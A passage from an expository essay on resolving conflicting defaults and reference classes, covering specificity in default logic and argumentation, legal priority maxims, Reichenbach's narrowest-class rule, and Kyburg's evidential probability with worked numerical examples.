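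But the revision has a drawback. If "emus are birds" is itself a default, we may no longer suppose "Edna is a bird", and only "Edna is an emu" can activate either argument. The two arguments are then equally specific. Wirth and Stolzenburg accept this because they think an intermediate step alone should not make an argument less specific. But the same reasoning makes the two arguments about the student equally specific, since students are only typically adults. If we knew only that someone was a student, specificity would then give us no conclusion about employment, even though we have a rule about students' employment. This conflicts with the principle Rintanen used to derive priorities, that a default should apply when its condition is all we know. The revised ordering is better where class membership is strict, as in zoology, while the older relation gives more believable answers about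 students. In the example of the wall with loose bricks, the revised ordering favours the tenant argument, as Loui does, because both the bricks and the road are known facts.

Both versions are still hard to compute, since the number of sets to test can grow exponentially. *The RatioLog Project* (2015) describes a practical workaround. The project used the revised ordering to rank candidate answers to questions, and limited the comparison to the rules that a theorem prover had used to derive those answers.

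### Compiling specificity into default logic

Delgrande and Schaub find the specificity conflicts in a set of rules and rewrite the rules before anyone reasons with them, rather than comparing finished arguments. They find the conflicts with part of System Z, Judea Pearl's method for sorting defaults into layers. System Z belongs to a family of conditional logics in which "birds fly" means, roughly, that in the most normal situations with a bird, the bird flies.

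The layers depend on toleration. A set of rules tolerates a default if the default's condition and conclusion can both be true without any rule in the set being broken. Suppose there are four rules: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. A winged, flying bird that is not a penguin breaks none of them, so the two rules about birds go into the lowest layer. Any penguin must break at least one, because together the rules require it both to fly and not to fly. The two rules about penguins therefore go into the next layer, which marks them as more specific. This ranking follows from the rules, so nobody has to supply it.

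System Z has two weaknesses as a complete theory of defaults. Once penguins are exceptional in one respect, they no longer inherit anything else from birds, so it does not follow that penguins have wings. Adding the unrelated rule that large animals are calm also leads to the odd conclusion that large animals are normally not penguins. Delgrande and Schaub avoid both problems by applying System Z's layers only to the smallest sets of rules that contain a specificity conflict. In the penguin example, the only such set consists of "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly", and the conflict disappears if any of these rules is removed.

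Within that set, the rules that conflict are "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly". The method turns "birds fly", the less specific rule, into a semi-normal default in Reiter's logic, with an exception for penguins. Reiter and Criscuolo wrote such exceptions by hand, but here a program can work them out. The rule about wings is not in the set, so the method leaves it unchanged and penguins have wings. The method also leaves conflicts that do not come from specificity unchanged.

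This approach handles the student example because it treats "students are adults" the same way whether or not the rule has exceptions. Adding rules never removes a conflict set that the program has already found, so the program can update its list as the rules grow. In the worst case, however, the number of conflict sets grows exponentially with the number of rules. System Z is still used under the name rational closure. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) extends it to rules that hold only from particular standpoints. In this extension, a narrower standpoint inherits the default beliefs of a broader one unless other information conflicts with them.

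### When authority or recency comes first

One objection to all these methods is that specificity is only one reason to prefer a default. Rintanen (1998) observes that priorities may come from different sources, and concludes that it makes sense to study them in the abstract. Poole had already conceded that knowledge of a particular subject may be a better basis than specificity for choosing between two explanations, and that a system that learns from examples often needs the most general theory that fits them rather than the most specific.

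The clearest cases come from law, which has three traditional maxims for conflicting rules: the more specific rule prevails (*lex specialis*), the rule from the higher authority prevails (*lex superior*), and the later rule prevails (*lex posterior*). The first two maxims conflict when a narrow local by-law contradicts a general statute. The content of the two rules doesn't show which body issued them, so a test of the kind Poole proposed could not detect that the by-law comes from the lower authority.

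*XAI-LAW* (2026) describes an attempt to encode Italian court rulings as logical rules. The researchers tried to settle contradictions between rulings with the three maxims, but the maxims sometimes conflicted. For example, a 2022 ruling by a court in Bari that neck pain is only a pain and not a medical condition contradicted another ruling. Recency favoured one ruling and authority favoured the other, so the researchers could only mark the pair as contradictory. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalises a principle that United States courts use for conflicting precedents. The principle is to follow the most recent decision of the highest court, and it does not mention specificity.

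Recent work on structured argumentation, which studies how arguments built from rules attack one another, mostly leaves the choice of priority open. In ASPIC+, a common framework that Prakken helped develop, one argument can attack another's premises, its conclusion or one of its steps, and a ranking of arguments helps decide which attacks succeed. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) defines this ranking without tying it to specificity or any other source. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) notes that in practice people usually rank the rules or premises first and derive the ranking of arguments from that. They might, for example, compare the last or the weakest default in each argument.

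Those who defend building specificity into the logic reply that it differs in kind from the other priorities. Prakken argued in 1991 that the meaning of the rules should determine specificity, not an outside ordering. Delgrande and Schaub likewise see an advantage in getting their priorities from the rules rather than from a user. Authority and dates are extra information that somebody has to record. If the rules already show that one is an exception to another, asking a user to rank them adds work, and the user may rank them wrongly.

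An example from etiquette supports this reply. Diners should not eat with their fingers, but they should if the food is asparagus. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) points out that authority and recency cannot help here, because we do not know who made either rule or when. Specificity still gives the obvious answer, which is to eat asparagus with one's fingers. It also limits how far the exception reaches. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) treats an extended version of the example, in which a separate duty unrelated to fingers still applies when there is asparagus.

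The reply shows that a program should work out specificity for itself, but not that it should rank specificity above everything else. A legislature may pass a general law to abolish older exceptions, and then the narrower rule should lose. It therefore seems best to treat the specificity principle as a default too, applying it unless there is evidence that authority, recency or reliability matters more. Some recent systems already keep the information this requires. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), for instance, describes a system that gives each norm a time stamp and checks whether the behaviour it covers falls within the scope of another norm.

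## Reichenbach's rule of the narrowest reference class

Once the specificity principle has picked out the rule about emus, we can apply it without measuring anything. A statistic is harder to use because we first have to estimate the frequency in the narrower class, and the estimate may be poor. Reichenbach's rule allows for this by limiting the choice to the narrowest class "for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, quotes this wording from Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949).

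Reichenbach's example is the life expectancy of a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis. The man belongs to both the class of 21-year-olds and the class of people with tuberculosis, so Reichenbach uses the narrower class of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. He ignores any further narrowing that leaves the frequency unchanged, such as restricting the class to people with the man's initials. Without reliable statistics for the shared class, he advises suspending judgement, although Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that a reasonable conclusion is often still possible.

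### Why a single case needs a class

Reichenbach defined a probability as the value that a relative frequency approaches as trials continue without end. A die has a probability of 5/6 of showing more than 1 if it does so in 5/6 of throws in the long run. A single throw has no long run, and in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of the 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach adds that nobody could test a probability for one throw. A throw of 4 is compatible with a probability of 5/6, but also with 3/4 or 1/6.

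People still have to act on single cases. Someone whose friend has tuberculosis wants to know about the friend, not about patients in general. Reichenbach answers that we can treat a prediction as true without believing it, as a gambler does when backing a horse. He calls such a prediction a posit, and the frequency in the chosen class determines its weight. Anyone who regularly backs the more probable outcome will be right more often in the long run. The same reasoning applies to events that happen only once, because they belong to a longer series that includes everything a person does on the basis of a probability, from ringing a doorbell to posting a letter.

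A frequentist must say which class the weight comes from. The death rate among 21-year-old men is the same whether or not anyone knows that one of them is ill, but the choice of class for that man depends on what we know about him. A cautious doctor will therefore order an X-ray to place him in a narrower class. Reichenbach expected the frequency to converge as the class narrows, though not necessarily to 0 or 1, because quantum mechanics may limit how predictable events are.

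Wesley Salmon later proposed using the broadest homogeneous class, meaning one in which no further division changes the frequency. But *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that no finite amount of data can confirm that a class is homogeneous, because the condition covers every possible division. Reichenbach's rule requires only statistics that someone could actually collect, but we must still judge which properties matter. Fetzer describes a morning when a 1970 Audi would not start. Moisture in the distributor may have contributed, while the driver's flannel overshirt presumably did not. On a frequency theory, the only way to tell is to compare many starts, and Fetzer objects that this is impossible once the description is so full that it fits only one start.

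### What a narrower class gains

Reichenbach defends the rule by counting successful predictions. Suppose half the members of a class have some property. If we predict the property every time, we are right half the time. Now suppose the class splits into two equal parts, in which the frequencies are one quarter and three quarters. If we predict the property's absence in the first part and its presence in the second, we are right three quarters of the time.

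This argument doesn't cover every useful split. Suppose 20 of 100 dogs are dachshunds. Five of the dachshunds have fleas and none of the other dogs do, so the rate is 0.05 for all the dogs, 0.25 for dachshunds and 0 for the rest. Because fleas are less likely than not in both groups, the best prediction for every dog is "no fleas" with or without the split, and it is right 95 times out of 100.

The split can still improve decisions. Reichenbach notes that we should go to the station to meet a friend who has a one in three chance of arriving, because missing the friend would be worse than a wasted trip. Similarly, if treating a dog costs £1 and leaving fleas untreated costs £10, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of fleas is above 0.1. An owner who uses 0.05 for every dog treats none of them, and the five untreated cases cost £50. An owner who uses the separate rates treats the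 20 dachshunds, which costs £20.

Squared error registers this kind of improvement. Count a dog as 1 if it has fleas and 0 if it does not. If the true frequency in a class is *p* and we give every member the estimate *q*, the average squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the estimate. The second reaches its minimum of zero when *q* = *p*, so the best single estimate for a class is its own frequency.

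Now divide the class into subclasses, where subclass *i* contains a share *wᵢ* of the members and has frequency *pᵢ*. If we use the overall rate *p* for everyone, each subclass has an extra error of (*p* − *pᵢ*)². If we use each subclass's own rate, this extra error disappears. The split therefore reduces the average error by

Σ *wᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p*)²,

which is the variance of the subclass frequencies. It can never be negative, and it is zero only when all the subclasses have the same frequency. For the 100 dogs, the errors are:

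| | Share of dogs | Error using 0.05 | Error using own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dachshunds | 0.2 | 0.2275 | 0.1875 |
| Other dogs | 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| All dogs | 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0375 |

The difference in the last row, 0.01, is the variance of the two rates: 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05².

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, extends the result from squared error to every proper scoring rule, meaning any measure of accuracy on which people expect to do best by reporting the probability they really hold. A forecaster who can sort things into groups but cannot tell the members of a group apart must give them all the same probability. Thorn shows that no probability earns a higher total score for the group than the group's own frequency. Thorn argues that this also answers the objection that some dogs matter more than others, because if the forecaster can recognise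 those dogs, they already form a group of their own, to which the theorem also applies.

Thorn notes that the theorem concerns the total score for a group, so it does not guarantee a better estimate for Flint. It also fails for some reasonable-looking measures of accuracy, such as the average size of the error without squaring. On that measure, the separate flea rates score 0.075, but an estimate of zero for every dog scores 0.05, which is better. That seems a reason to distrust the measure, because it rewards a forecaster for reporting that dachshunds never have fleas. Most importantly, the theorem assumes the forecaster knows the exact frequency in every group.

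### How much data makes a rate reliable

Suppose a vet knows that the overall flea rate is 0.05 and that dogs other than dachshunds have no fleas, but has to estimate the dachshund rate from *n* dachshunds, drawn at random from a large population in which the true rate is 0.25. The sample rate has an expected squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 / *n*, or 0.1875/*n*. Dachshunds are a fifth of the 100 dogs, so this adds 0.0375/*n* to the average error over all the dogs.

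The split reduces error by 0.01, but sampling error adds 0.0375/*n*, so the split helps only with a sample of at least four dachshunds. With three, sampling error adds 0.0125, and the vet would do better on average to use 0.05 for every dog. To improve the predictions for dachshunds alone, the vet needs a sample of at least five, because part of the 0.01 reduction comes from giving the other dogs a rate of zero.

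More generally, if the broad rate *q* is known exactly and the true rate in the narrow class is *p*, the narrow estimate is better for members of that class when

*n* > *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − *q*)².

This gives "reliable" a definite meaning in Reichenbach's rule. A narrow rate is reliable enough when its sampling error is smaller than the error from ignoring the difference between the classes. No fixed sample size can guarantee that. If five per cent of dogs and two per cent of dachshunds have fleas, 22 dachshunds are enough. If the dachshund rate is four per cent, the vet needs more than 384. If it is the same as for other dogs, no sample is large enough, so we have a reason, and not just permission, to ignore irrelevant classes.

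The formula is hard to use because it contains *p*, the rate that the vet is trying to find. A survey of fifty dachshunds is large enough if their true rate is two per cent but far too small if it is four, and it includes too few dogs to show which rate is correct. Shrinkage avoids the choice between the two rates by pulling the narrow estimate towards the broad one.

### Artificial classes

Taken literally, the rule also permits classes that nobody should use. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* asks how likely Flint, a dachshund, is to live for at least twelve years, given that 40 per cent of dogs and 70 per cent of dachshunds do. The sensible answer is 0.7. But suppose there are 100 dachshunds, and consider the class of Flint and every dachshund that will die before the age of twelve. If Flint will die before twelve, the class has 30 members and none of them reaches that age. If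 he won't, it has 31 members and only Flint reaches twelve. Either way, the frequency is at most 1/31. This class is narrower than the class of dachshunds and we know its frequency fairly precisely, so the rule seems to imply that Flint will almost certainly die before twelve.

Henry Kyburg noticed this problem in 1961. He and later philosophers dealt with it by requiring classes to be "projectable" (roughly, suitable for generalisation), but according to Thorn they gave no test for this. Thorn starts from the assumption in direct inference that Flint is as likely to have the property as a randomly chosen member of the class. We know this assumption fails for the artificial class, because we know that every other member will die before twelve and we don't know this about Flint.

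A broad class can be artificial as well. Suppose that at least 90 per cent of birds can fly, that there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, and that we don't know whether sea tortoises can fly. Then at least 9/11 of the animals that are either birds or sea tortoises can fly. Herman is a sea tortoise. The combined class is the narrowest one containing Herman for which we have a useful figure, so the rule implies that Herman can probably fly. But the figure comes entirely from the birds, and we know that Herman isn't a bird.

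Thorn excludes a statistic if we can work it out only by treating a part of the class that contains the individual separately from the rest, and what we know about either part distinguishes the two. The flea rate for dachshunds passes because we can find it by examining dachshunds without treating Flint separately. The lifespan figure fails because we have to treat Flint separately from the other members to calculate it, and the figure for birds or sea tortoises fails because we have to treat the birds separately from the sea tortoises. This is a clear improvement on an undefined notion of projectability, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Thorn's definition excludes a statistic only if every possible justification for it has this fault, and Thorn concedes that this may be impossible to check in practice.

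### A vague narrow figure or a precise broad one

Often we know something about the narrower class, but not its exact frequency. Suppose 51 per cent of all balls in ACME urns are red, and we want the probability that a particular ball in one of these urns is red. The urn holds 100 balls, and the lighting shows only whether a ball is white. We count 49 white balls, so at most 51 are red. Kyburg's rules, which compare intervals of possible frequencies, still give a probability of 0.51. Thorn objects that 0.51 was a reasonable estimate before the count, but is now the highest possible frequency of red balls in the urn.

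In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn tries to remove the need to choose. The method uses the broad statistic to produce a precise estimate for the narrow class, and then applies the usual preference for the narrower one. Company B has 100 soldiers, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to its ten-member command unit. In some companies 20 per cent of the command unit are NCOs and in others 30 per cent, and we do not know which kind Company B is. Thorn proceeds in three steps:

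1. Consider every possible group of ten soldiers from the company that contains either two or three NCOs. The command unit is one of these groups.
2. Count how many groups there are of each kind. There are slightly more with two NCOs, about 52.6 per cent of the total, against 47.4 per cent with three. Treat these percentages as the probabilities for the command unit.
3. Take the weighted average, 0.526 × 0.2 + 0.474 × 0.3, which is about 0.247. (Thorn's own figure is slightly higher, 0.2485.) This is the probability that Bill is an NCO.

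If we knew nothing about NCOs in the command unit, the first step would include every group of ten. The average frequency over all those groups equals the company's frequency, so Bill's probability would be 0.25. The precise figure for the broad class therefore also applies to a narrower class about which we know nothing.

Wallmann argues that Thorn's method leads to unreasonable probabilities and proposes a Bayesian alternative with a different starting assumption. Thorn's method does seem to go wrong in some simple cases. Suppose a quarter of the soldiers in an army of a million are NCOs, and all we know about one division of 10,000 is that its share of NCOs is between 30 and 60 per cent. Almost all the possible groups of 10,000 in that range have a share very close to 30 per cent, because higher shares are far rarer in random groups. The method therefore puts the probability that a member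 of the division is an NCO at almost exactly 0.30. But nobody formed the division by drawing soldiers at random, and if we already know its share of NCOs is unusual, we have little reason to be confident that it is only just inside the range. Thorn's method looks sound for small groups that resemble random selections, but much weaker for large groups that exist for a reason, which include most reference classes of interest, such as breeds and age groups.

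### Whether other theories of probability escape

Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the main rivals of frequentism also face the problem of choosing a reference class. Critics of frequentism often treat it as a difficulty for that theory alone.

The classical theory, which goes back to Laplace, defines probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how we list the cases. In an example of Thorn's, the members of a group are small, medium or large in the ratio 1:8:1. If we treat the three sizes as the equally possible cases, the probability that a given member is large is 1/3, but if we treat the individual members as the cases, it is 1/10. Logical theories, such as those of Keynes and Carnap, define probability as the degree to which some evidence supports a statement, so the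 probability changes when the evidence changes from "the patient is forty" to "the patient has tuberculosis".

On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Fetzer recommends Karl Popper's version of this theory as a replacement for Reichenbach's. But the attempt to start the Audi was an instance of starting a car, starting a six-year-old car and starting a car on a misty morning, and these set-ups may have different tendencies. Subjectivists identify probability with a person's degree of belief. Those who require only that a person's beliefs be consistent avoid the problem but have no advice about Flint. Those who also want beliefs to match known frequencies must explain which frequencies they mean.

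Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion. Textbooks usually define it as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities, but Hájek thinks this gets the order wrong, because the probability of an event always depends on some condition, even if it is unstated. The probability that Flint has fleas given that Flint is a dog can therefore differ from the probability given that Flint is a dachshund, without contradiction. Flint's owner must still decide which of these two probabilities to act on.

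Reichenbach could have accepted much of this. He also held that a probability relates two classes, and that a statement about a single case has only a "fictitious meaning" (quoted by Fetzer). Thorn replies in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that Hájek's scepticism about direct inference relies on peculiarities of Reichenbach's account, and that describing the problem does not show that it has no solution. This is a fair reply about direct inference, but it doesn't answer the point about the other theories.

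Another reply is that we should condition on everything we know. Thorn points out that this principle of total evidence determines what we condition on, but not the resulting probability. Suppose we know that 60 per cent of a broad class and 90 per cent of a narrow one have some property, and that an individual belongs to both. Total evidence requires us to use our prior probability conditional on all of these facts, but nothing in the principle makes that probability 0.9. In a similar dispute in medicine, Jonathan Fuller has argued that doctors can avoid some important problems by interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, responds that Fuller has misidentified the issue. A doctor with a degree of belief about one patient still needs a reason to choose that number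 over another.

The accuracy argument gives such a reason without depending on any particular theory of what probability is. If we know both frequencies, using 0.9 for members of the narrow class leads to smaller errors than using 0.6. This is a good answer to the practical question Hájek leaves open, as long as one class lies inside the other and we know the narrower class's frequency well enough.

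## Kyburg's rules for conflicting statistics

The accuracy argument for narrow classes depends on our knowing their frequencies, but a survey gives only a range of plausible frequencies. The philosopher Henry Kyburg based his theory of evidential probability on such ranges. The theory gives each statement an interval of probability and has fixed rules for choosing among conflicting reference classes. Peden (2017), in *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability*, traces its development from 1961 to 2001. Throughout that time, Kyburg held that a probability relates a statement to a body of evidence and must rest on information about frequencies. As under Reichenbach's rule, the narrower class often prevails, but not when our knowledge of it is too vague to contradict the statistic for the broader class.

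### Which statistics apply

Teng and Wheeler, in *Robustness of Evidential Probability*, write a statistical statement as

%*x*(τ(*x*), ρ(*x*), [*l*, *u*]).

This means a share between *l* and *u* of the things that satisfy ρ also satisfy τ. The reference formula, ρ, defines the reference class, and the target formula, τ, describes the property in question. For instance, if between 4.4 and 5.6 per cent of dogs have fleas, ρ(*x*) is "*x* is a dog", τ(*x*) is "*x* has fleas" and the interval is [0.044, 0.056]. In *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, Kyburg argues that intervals suit statistical knowledge better than single numbers, because a sample can justify confidence only that a frequency lies within certain limits.

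The statistics belong to a body of accepted knowledge, along with ordinary statements such as "Flint is a dachshund" and "all dachshunds are dogs". A statement can be accepted if its chance of being false is at most a small threshold, δ. Accepted statements can therefore be wrong, and a long list of them probably contains an error. If a hundred independent statements each have a one per cent chance of being false, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is false. Kyburg therefore did not require people to accept everything that follows from their accepted statements taken together.

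To find the probability that Flint has fleas, we first collect every accepted statistic that applies to the question. Kyburg treats statements as interchangeable if we know they are either both true or both false. In *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (1988), he imagines deciding to have chocolate ice cream if and only if the next coin toss lands tails. Statistics about coin tosses then give the probability that he has chocolate, even if nobody has studied such choices.

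Not every class can serve as a reference class. According to Peden, Kyburg and the computer scientist Choh Man Teng start from a list of permitted classes, which can be combined with "and" but not with "or". This excludes the class of animals that are either birds or sea tortoises, which would make it seem likely that Herman the sea tortoise could fly. The formal theory does not explain how to draw up the list.

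At least one statistic is always available, because the class that contains only Flint has the interval [0, 1]. If we know nothing better, the probability is [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance.

### Conflict and the rule of richness

Two intervals conflict when neither contains the other. By this definition, [0.40, 0.50] conflicts with [0.45, 0.60] even though they overlap, but it does not conflict with [0.30, 0.90]. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, explains that nested intervals are supposed to indicate agreement. Teng and Wheeler resolve conflicts with three rules, applied in this order:

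1. Richness: if one of two conflicting statistics comes from a marginal distribution and the other from the full joint distribution, discard the marginal one.
2. Specificity: if two of the remaining statistics conflict and we know that one reference class lies inside the other, discard the statistic for the broader class.
3. Strength: from the statistics that remain, take the shortest cover of any non-empty set that is closed under difference.

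A joint distribution describes how several quantities vary together, such as the urn someone chooses and the colour of the ball they draw from it. A marginal distribution describes one of those quantities on its own.

Suppose a small urn holds 10 balls, 9 of them white, and a large urn holds 90 balls, also with 9 white. Of the 100 balls, 18 are white, so the pooled frequency is 0.18. Now somebody picks an urn at random and then draws a ball from it at random. The frequency of white under this procedure is

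½ × 9/10 + ½ × 9/90 = 0.5.

0.18 would be right if every ball had the same chance of being drawn. Under the two-stage procedure, each ball in the small urn has a 1/20 chance and each ball in the large urn has a 1/180 chance, so we should use 0.5. Specificity cannot give this result, because the relevant class is a set of urn-ball pairs, which is not a subset of the balls.

Richness also allows some Bayesian reasoning, which uses Bayes' theorem to revise a probability in light of evidence. If the ball turns out to be white, the probability that it came from the small urn is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Merely counting white balls would give 0.5, since each urn holds nine of them. Peden notes that Kyburg accepts such reasoning as long as it starts from known frequencies, as it does here.

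### Specificity, strength and three intervals

The rule of strength depends on two definitions. The cover of a set of intervals is the shortest interval that includes all of them. A set is closed under difference if it contains every available interval that conflicts with one of its members. We therefore cannot make the answer more precise by dropping a statistic that conflicts with one we keep, but we can drop a vague statistic that conflicts with none of those we keep.

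Suppose that between 40 and 50 per cent of people with a certain illness recover within a month. A particular patient also belongs to another class, for which we have a separate statistic. The answer depends on how the two classes and their intervals are related:

| Other class | Its interval | Conflict with [0.40, 0.50]? | Probability of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass | [0.60, 0.70] | Yes | [0.60, 0.70] |
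| Subclass | [0.30, 0.90] | No | [0.40, 0.50] |
| Incomparable class | [0.60, 0.70] | Yes | [0.40, 0.70] |

In the first row, specificity removes the broad statistic, just as the penguin rule overrides the bird rule. In the second row, specificity has no effect because the intervals do not conflict. The set containing only [0.40, 0.50] is closed under difference, and no other closed set has a shorter cover, so the broad class's statistic is used instead of the subclass's. In the third row, any closed set that contains one interval must contain both, so the answer is their cover.

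These rules give a definite answer about Flint. Suppose that 250 of 5,000 dogs in one survey had fleas, and 1 of 50 dachshunds in another. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the rate is about [0.044, 0.056] for dogs and [0.0005, 0.11] for dachshunds. The dachshund interval contains the dog interval, so Flint's probability is [0.044, 0.056]. If the second survey had found fleas on 10 of 500 dachshunds, its interval would be about [0.01, 0.04]. That conflicts with the interval for dogs, so Flint's probability would be the dachshund interval. An advantage over Reichenbach's rule is that nobody has to decide in advance how large a sample counts as reliable.

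The disadvantage is that the switch from one class to the other is abrupt. Suppose the recovery rate in a subclass is [0.40, 0.90]. This contains the larger class's interval, [0.40, 0.50], so the patient's probability is [0.40, 0.50]. If further research rules out rates below 0.41 for the subclass, the intervals conflict, and the patient's probability becomes [0.41, 0.90]. Learning slightly more about the patient's own group has made the interval almost five times as wide. A wider interval is not always a fault, because new evidence can show that an earlier estimate was too confident. But it is hard to see why excluding one percentage point should have such a large effect.

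### How vague statistics interfere

An earlier version of the system, which Peden takes from Kyburg and Teng (2001), has a rule of precision instead of the rule of strength. If one remaining interval lies inside all the others, the rule of precision gives that interval. Otherwise, it gives the cover of all the remaining intervals. Suppose that 50 to 60 per cent of full-time workers and 65 to 70 per cent of graduates voted in an election. For a graduate who works full-time, the rules of precision and strength both give [0.50, 0.70].

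The rules of precision and strength can differ if there is a third statistic. If the same person owns a home, and between 40 and 80 per cent of homeowners voted, Peden's wording of the rule of precision gives [0.40, 0.80]. The rule of strength still gives [0.50, 0.70], because the interval for homeowners does not conflict with either of the others. Read literally, the rule of precision would give [0, 1] whenever two statistics conflict, because the interval for the class containing only this person is always [0, 1]. Peden clearly does not intend this, and says that the trivial interval drops out when anything more precise is available. The rule of strength excludes it without a separate instruction.

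Yet vague evidence can still widen the answer under the rule of strength. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1991), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, illustrate the problem with a hungry agent who has found some berries and has four statistics about which berries are good to eat:

- red berries: [0.70, 0.90]
- berries from this region: [0.70, 0.75]
- soft berries: [0.35, 0.45]
- berries picked on rainy days: [0.30, 0.50]

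The berries belong to all four classes, and the agent does not know whether any class lies inside another. The interval for red berries contains the one for the region, and the interval for rainy days contains the one for soft berries. Every other pair of intervals conflicts. Kyburg's own proposal of the same year therefore gave the cover of all four, [0.30, 0.90].

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg think that the two vaguer statistics should not widen the answer in this way. Their revised procedure is easiest to follow in its shorter form:

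1. Take the narrowest interval, and set aside every other interval that contains it.
2. Do the same with the narrowest interval that is left, and continue until none remain.
3. Take the cover of the intervals chosen in this way.

For the berries, this selects the interval for the region and then the one for soft berries, which gives [0.35, 0.75]. The result is never wider than under the original procedure and is sometimes much narrower. With the intervals [0.3, 0.4], [0, 0.5], [0.4, 0.7] and [0.4, 1], the original gives [0, 1] and the revision gives [0.3, 0.7]. Later accounts of the system did not adopt the change. The rule of strength that Teng and Wheeler state still gives [0.30, 0.90] for the berries. *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks* (Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, 2008) describes that rule as controversial.

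The revision assumes that a wide interval adds nothing to a narrower one inside it. That is reasonable when both intervals estimate the same quantity, but the rate for rainy days and the rate for soft berries are different quantities. The nested intervals show only that the two rates could be equal, and they could just as well be 0.32 and 0.44. The wider answer therefore seems safer, although it guarantees nothing either. As Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg acknowledge, the rates for two classes put no useful limits on the rate where the classes overlap. If 80 of 100 red berries and 80 of 100 soft berries are good, and 20 berries are both red and soft, all 20 could be bad.

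### The dispute over Bayesian conditioning

Bayesians hold that when we learn something new, our probability for a statement should become our earlier probability for it conditional on the new information. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld objected that evidential probability conflicts with this rule, called conditioning. Levi (2002), in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, argues that people should sometimes leave their probabilities indeterminate, but that each of the probabilities they allow should still change by conditioning, so he did not object to intervals as such.

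In Levi's clearest example, one urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and another holds 10 black and 90 white. Somebody draws a ball at random from one of the urns, and we have no information about how they chose the urn. The draw is a winner if the ball has the more common colour in its urn. Whichever urn it is, 90 per cent of draws are winners, so the probability of a winner is 0.9.

We now see that the ball is black, so the draw is a winner only if it came from the mostly black urn. The narrower class, draws that produce a black ball, has an unknown frequency of winners, so its interval is [0, 1]. This interval contains 0.9, so the two statistics do not conflict, and under Kyburg's rules the probability that the draw is a winner stays at 0.9. The probability that the ball came from the mostly black urn is now 0.9, although before the draw it was [0, 1].

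Conditioning cannot produce that result. If the mostly black urn had a probability of *c* before the draw, its probability after a black ball is

0.9*c* / (0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*)).

This equals 0.9 only when *c* is 0.5. If *c* is 0.1, the result is 0.5, and if *c* is 0.01, it is about 0.08. Someone who allows every value of *c* from 0 to 1 before the draw must also allow every value of the result afterwards. Levi complains that Kyburg promises "something for nothing", because he derives a precise probability from complete ignorance and a single ball.

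In another of Levi's examples, the broad class prevails even though we know a good deal about the narrow one. A fair coin decides which of two urns a ball is drawn from, and each urn holds 100 balls. The urn for heads has 90 red balls and 10 blue ones. The urn for tails has one white ball, either 80 or 90 red balls, and the rest blue. The coin lands tails. The frequency of red is [0.85, 0.90] over both outcomes of the toss and [0.80, 0.90] given tails. Because the wider interval contains the narrower one, Kyburg's rules give [0.85, 0.90], which partly reflects an urn that we know was not used.

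The answers for the other colours make this worse. The frequency of white is 0.005 over both outcomes and 0.01 given tails, so those figures conflict and the tails figure prevails. For blue, the broad interval prevails again, and it is [0.095, 0.145]. (Levi gives the upper end as 0.195, apparently by mistake.) But if the urn has 90 red balls, its share of blue is 0.09, which is too low for that interval. If it has 80, its share of red is too low. The chosen intervals therefore fit neither of the urn's two possible contents. They make sense only as an average of the two, weighted by a probability between 0.5 and 0.95 that the urn has 90 red balls, and nothing we know supports such a probability.

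Levi would instead always use the narrowest class to which we know the trial belongs. Kyburg replied in *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference* (1983) that such a principle, applied generally, leads to trivial results. If 90 per cent of Swedes are Protestants and Petersen is a Swede picked at random, the probability that Petersen is a Protestant is 0.9. If we then learn that Petersen owns a red bicycle, the narrowest class becomes Swedes with red bicycles. Nobody has counted the Protestants in that class, so the interval for the probability is [0, 1] or close to it. We know some detail of this sort about almost everyone, so direct inference would hardly ever give a useful answer.

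In *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, Kyburg also objects more generally to the prior probabilities from which conditioning starts. He argues that a precise prior does not show whether it is a wild guess or a judgement based on long experience, and that Bayesians ask for one even when the experts admit total ignorance. Kyburg and the Bayesians disagree much less when frequencies supply the priors. If a fair coin toss had decided between the mostly black and mostly white urns, both would agree on 0.9. Peden concludes that the two approaches give identical results when all the frequencies are exact and new evidence takes the form of new joint distributions.

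Levi can answer the point about bicycles by judging them irrelevant to religion, which lets the probability stay at 0.9. The statistics do not supply this judgement about Petersen, and Kyburg wanted to avoid judgements of this kind. But it at least makes explicit an assumption that is implicit in Kyburg's rules.

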